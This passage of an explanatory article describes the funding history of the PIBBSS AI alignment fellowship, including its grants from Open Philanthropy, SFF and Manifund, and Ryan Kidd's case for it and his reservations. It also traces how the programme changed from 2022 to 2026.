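| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $239,000 | Summer fellowship |
| Second half of 2023 | SFF | $186,000 | General support |
| 2024 | Manifund (Kidd) | $25,000 | PIBBSS's programmes |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,686,290 in three grants | Summer fellowship |
| 2025 | SFF | $20,000, plus $994,000‡ | General support |
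| December 2025 | Manifund (Leech) | $25,000 | PIBBSS's programmes |
| 2026 | SFF | $82,000, plus $482,000‡ | General support |

The ‡ marks a matching pledge, which SFF pays only if the organisation raises money from others. The sum of the two SFF figures therefore overstates what PIBBSS could count on. In 2025 only about 2 per cent of the SFF offer was unconditional. It is unclear how much of either pledge PIBBSS has collected, or whether Open Philanthropy's large grants counted as outside money. Leech mentioned the match as a bonus when he recommended PIBBSS to other donors, since a donation might also release money from SFF.

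Excluding pledges, about four-fifths of the money in the table came from Open Philanthropy. PIBBSS therefore depended heavily on one funder, and it did not have large savings to fall back on. Leech, who had once volunteered on its admissions team, believed it usually had less than a year's money in hand, although its strategy was to back many long shots and wait for a few to succeed.

### The $240,000 that SFF does not list

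A spreadsheet of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2024 round lists two other figures for PIBBSS, $240,000 and $49,000, which correspond to two stages of the same process. SFF's main process takes months, so in 2022 it gave about 20 volunteers individual budgets for faster grants. These "speculation grantors" had about $4 million between them, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. A volunteer's budget later grows or shrinks depending on how highly their grants are rated in the main process.

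The spreadsheet lists a $240,000 speculation grant to PIBBSS and the $49,000 that the main process later recommended. Because the speculation grant was larger, PIBBSS was due nothing more. The volunteers had evidently been much keener on PIBBSS than the people who assessed it later.

It is doubtful whether the $240,000 should count as a grant, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not include PIBBSS in its own list for 2024. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) puts the total by which speculation grants exceeded later recommendations at $0.85 million. Seven other organisations in the announcement account for all of that, so the total does not include the $191,000 that PIBBSS would have added. SFF warned that some grants might fall through and that others might be added to the list later. The spreadsheet may reflect an earlier stage of the round.

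### Money that PIBBSS holds for others

PIBBSS had no legal entity of its own at first. EA Switzerland received PIBBSS's first LTFF grant, and Epistea, a Czech organisation, received its SFF grant in 2023. By SFF's 2025 round, a charity called Principles of Intelligence received the money directly, and in the 2026 round SFF also used that name for PIBBSS itself.

In 2026 the charity also received SFF grants for three other projects:

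| Project | Firm grants | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Foundations Field Network, technical research | $203,000 | none |
| Iliad | $20,000 | $159,000 |
| The Alignment Journal | $170,000 | none |

These firm grants total $393,000, almost five times the $82,000 that SFF gave Principles of Intelligence for its own work that year. Adding up everything paid to the charity would therefore greatly overstate the fellowship's funding. Still, other projects now used the organisation to hold their grants, a sign of how established it had become.

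### Ryan Kidd's case for PIBBSS

Kidd helps run MATS, a larger programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. He gave PIBBSS $25,000 and explained why on Manifund and in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024). MATS competes with PIBBSS for donors and to some extent for applicants, so his support is stronger evidence in PIBBSS's favour than a friend's would be. But $25,000 was the minimum the project needed to go ahead on Manifund, and less than 1 per cent of the $3 million PIBBSS was asking for. Kidd admitted that his money probably made less difference there than it would have at a smaller project.

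Kidd saw PIBBSS as a home for "blue-sky" research, which will probably fail but could matter a great deal if alignment turns out to be harder than he expected. For example, AI systems might never become reliable enough to do alignment research for their developers, or their abilities might suddenly outgrow the methods that had kept them safe. He thought MATS had the better mix of research when judged on its own, but that more blue-sky research would be a useful addition because MATS and the AI companies already did so much applied work.

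Kidd's second argument was about people he called "connectors", who turn a loose theory into something others can test. The few who succeed often found organisations or lines of research. He thought connectors needed 12 to 24 months to develop, while MATS lasted ten weeks and chose people to suit its mentors' interests. The PIBBSS fellowship lasted about three months, only slightly longer than MATS. The argument applies better to PIBBSS's affiliate programme, which began in 2024 and supports researchers for six months or more.

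Kidd also liked PIBBSS's record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science. He named Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who studies what language models represent internally, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants to make AI companies liable for the risks they create.

A commenter called James doubted that the theory would ever matter, because he expected companies to use easier methods whatever the theorists found. He thought those methods would probably be good enough if AI improved slowly, and that nobody would have time to use anything better if it improved very fast. Kidd answered that theory could still help if progress stalled for some years, or if people had to check alignment research done by AI. James found the need to check AI's research the most persuasive argument for such work. It is a good argument, since people who cannot say what a correct solution would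 look like will struggle to judge one proposed by an AI system.

### Kidd's reservations and the replies

Kidd worried most that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. He wrote that this might attract funding, but that the field needed somewhere for "weird ideas".

Ammann had handed over the leadership by then but remained on the board. She replied that she had not been entirely happy with the research PIBBSS produced after the first two years. She had watched many intriguing theories come to nothing because nobody found a way to test them, and she now wanted theorists to get regular feedback from experiments. She favoured giving 10 to 15 per cent of fellowship places, or two to three in a cohort of 20, to people doing experimental machine learning, and would start to worry above 20 per cent.

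Lucas Teixeira, the new research director, called the changes updates to the founding idea. Teixeira argued that current AI models, like brains and markets, are only stand-ins for the systems that worry alignment researchers, but are probably closer ones. Adam Scholl, another commenter, objected that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon had hardly depended on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira doubted that Carnot or Shannon could have done their work without the industrial technology around them, but agreed that the fellowship should not be limited to one person's taste. A selection committee assessed the fellowship's applicants, and the mentors made the final choice.

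The replies are fairly convincing about the fellowship but less so about the affiliates, where Teixeira acknowledged that the choice of researchers followed their own preferences more closely. An unusual theorist with no experiment in mind might therefore get a summer fellowship at PIBBSS but find it hard to stay on as an affiliate.

Kidd also wanted PIBBSS to publish how it selected applicants and set research priorities. PIBBSS replied that people who knew the programme read the applications, then set work trials, held interviews and matched candidates with mentors. It admitted that this process would have to become more robust if the fellowship grew. Clem, who had led the 2024 fellowship, agreed with Kidd that PIBBSS was not very good at opening these decisions to outside comment.

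### How the fellowship changed

The 2023 round had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. PIBBSS offered a residency so that fellows could work together in person instead of from different countries. It also required them to write up their research, to address a problem from 2022, when readers could see very little of what the fellows had done. Publication could still be slow. One project from the first fellowship, on how a reinforcement-learning system might adjust its own motivation as it develops, appeared at a cognitive science conference only in 2024.

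Weil was a success of the fellowship's second round, in 2023. He began his work on liability during the fellowship and later joined the PIBBSS board. The 2022 organisers had struggled to attract legal and social theorists, so his participation was a useful result, although recruiting one law professor does not show that they had solved the problem.

By 2024 PIBBSS was seeking more senior researchers, from those midway through a doctorate to professors. One fellow that year, Yevgeny Liokumovich, was an assistant professor of mathematics who used geometric analysis to study why neural networks perform well on data they have not seen. He planned to have his students work on related problems. A professor may be harder to recruit than a doctoral student, but can bring several others into the field without PIBBSS paying for them.

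PIBBSS also paired theorists with experienced research engineers to address the lack of machine-learning skills that had held back the 2022 projects. It credits this with much better and faster experiments in Shai's project. Shai studied the internal states of language models using computational mechanics, a theory of what a system must remember about the past to predict the future. Similar attempts to transfer ideas between distant fields had stalled in 2022. Shai later founded the research organisation Simplex. However, he had more than a decade of research experience, and his ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to support them, so a newcomer with a rough idea might not do as well in three months.

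PIBBSS's later work cost far more than its first summer fellowship. In its Manifund appeal, PIBBSS estimated that a bare-bones year with 10 fellows and four technical staff would cost $1.2 million. A $3 million budget would have covered 18 months, 20 fellows and seven technical staff. Open Philanthropy gave $1.69 million for the 2025 fellowship, seven times its 2023 grant, and described the purpose of both grants in the same words, as research on parallels between natural and artificial intelligence.

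In 2026 the summer fellowship was in London and paid $4,000 a month, a third more than in 2022. The first winter fellowship was due to start in Cape Town that November.
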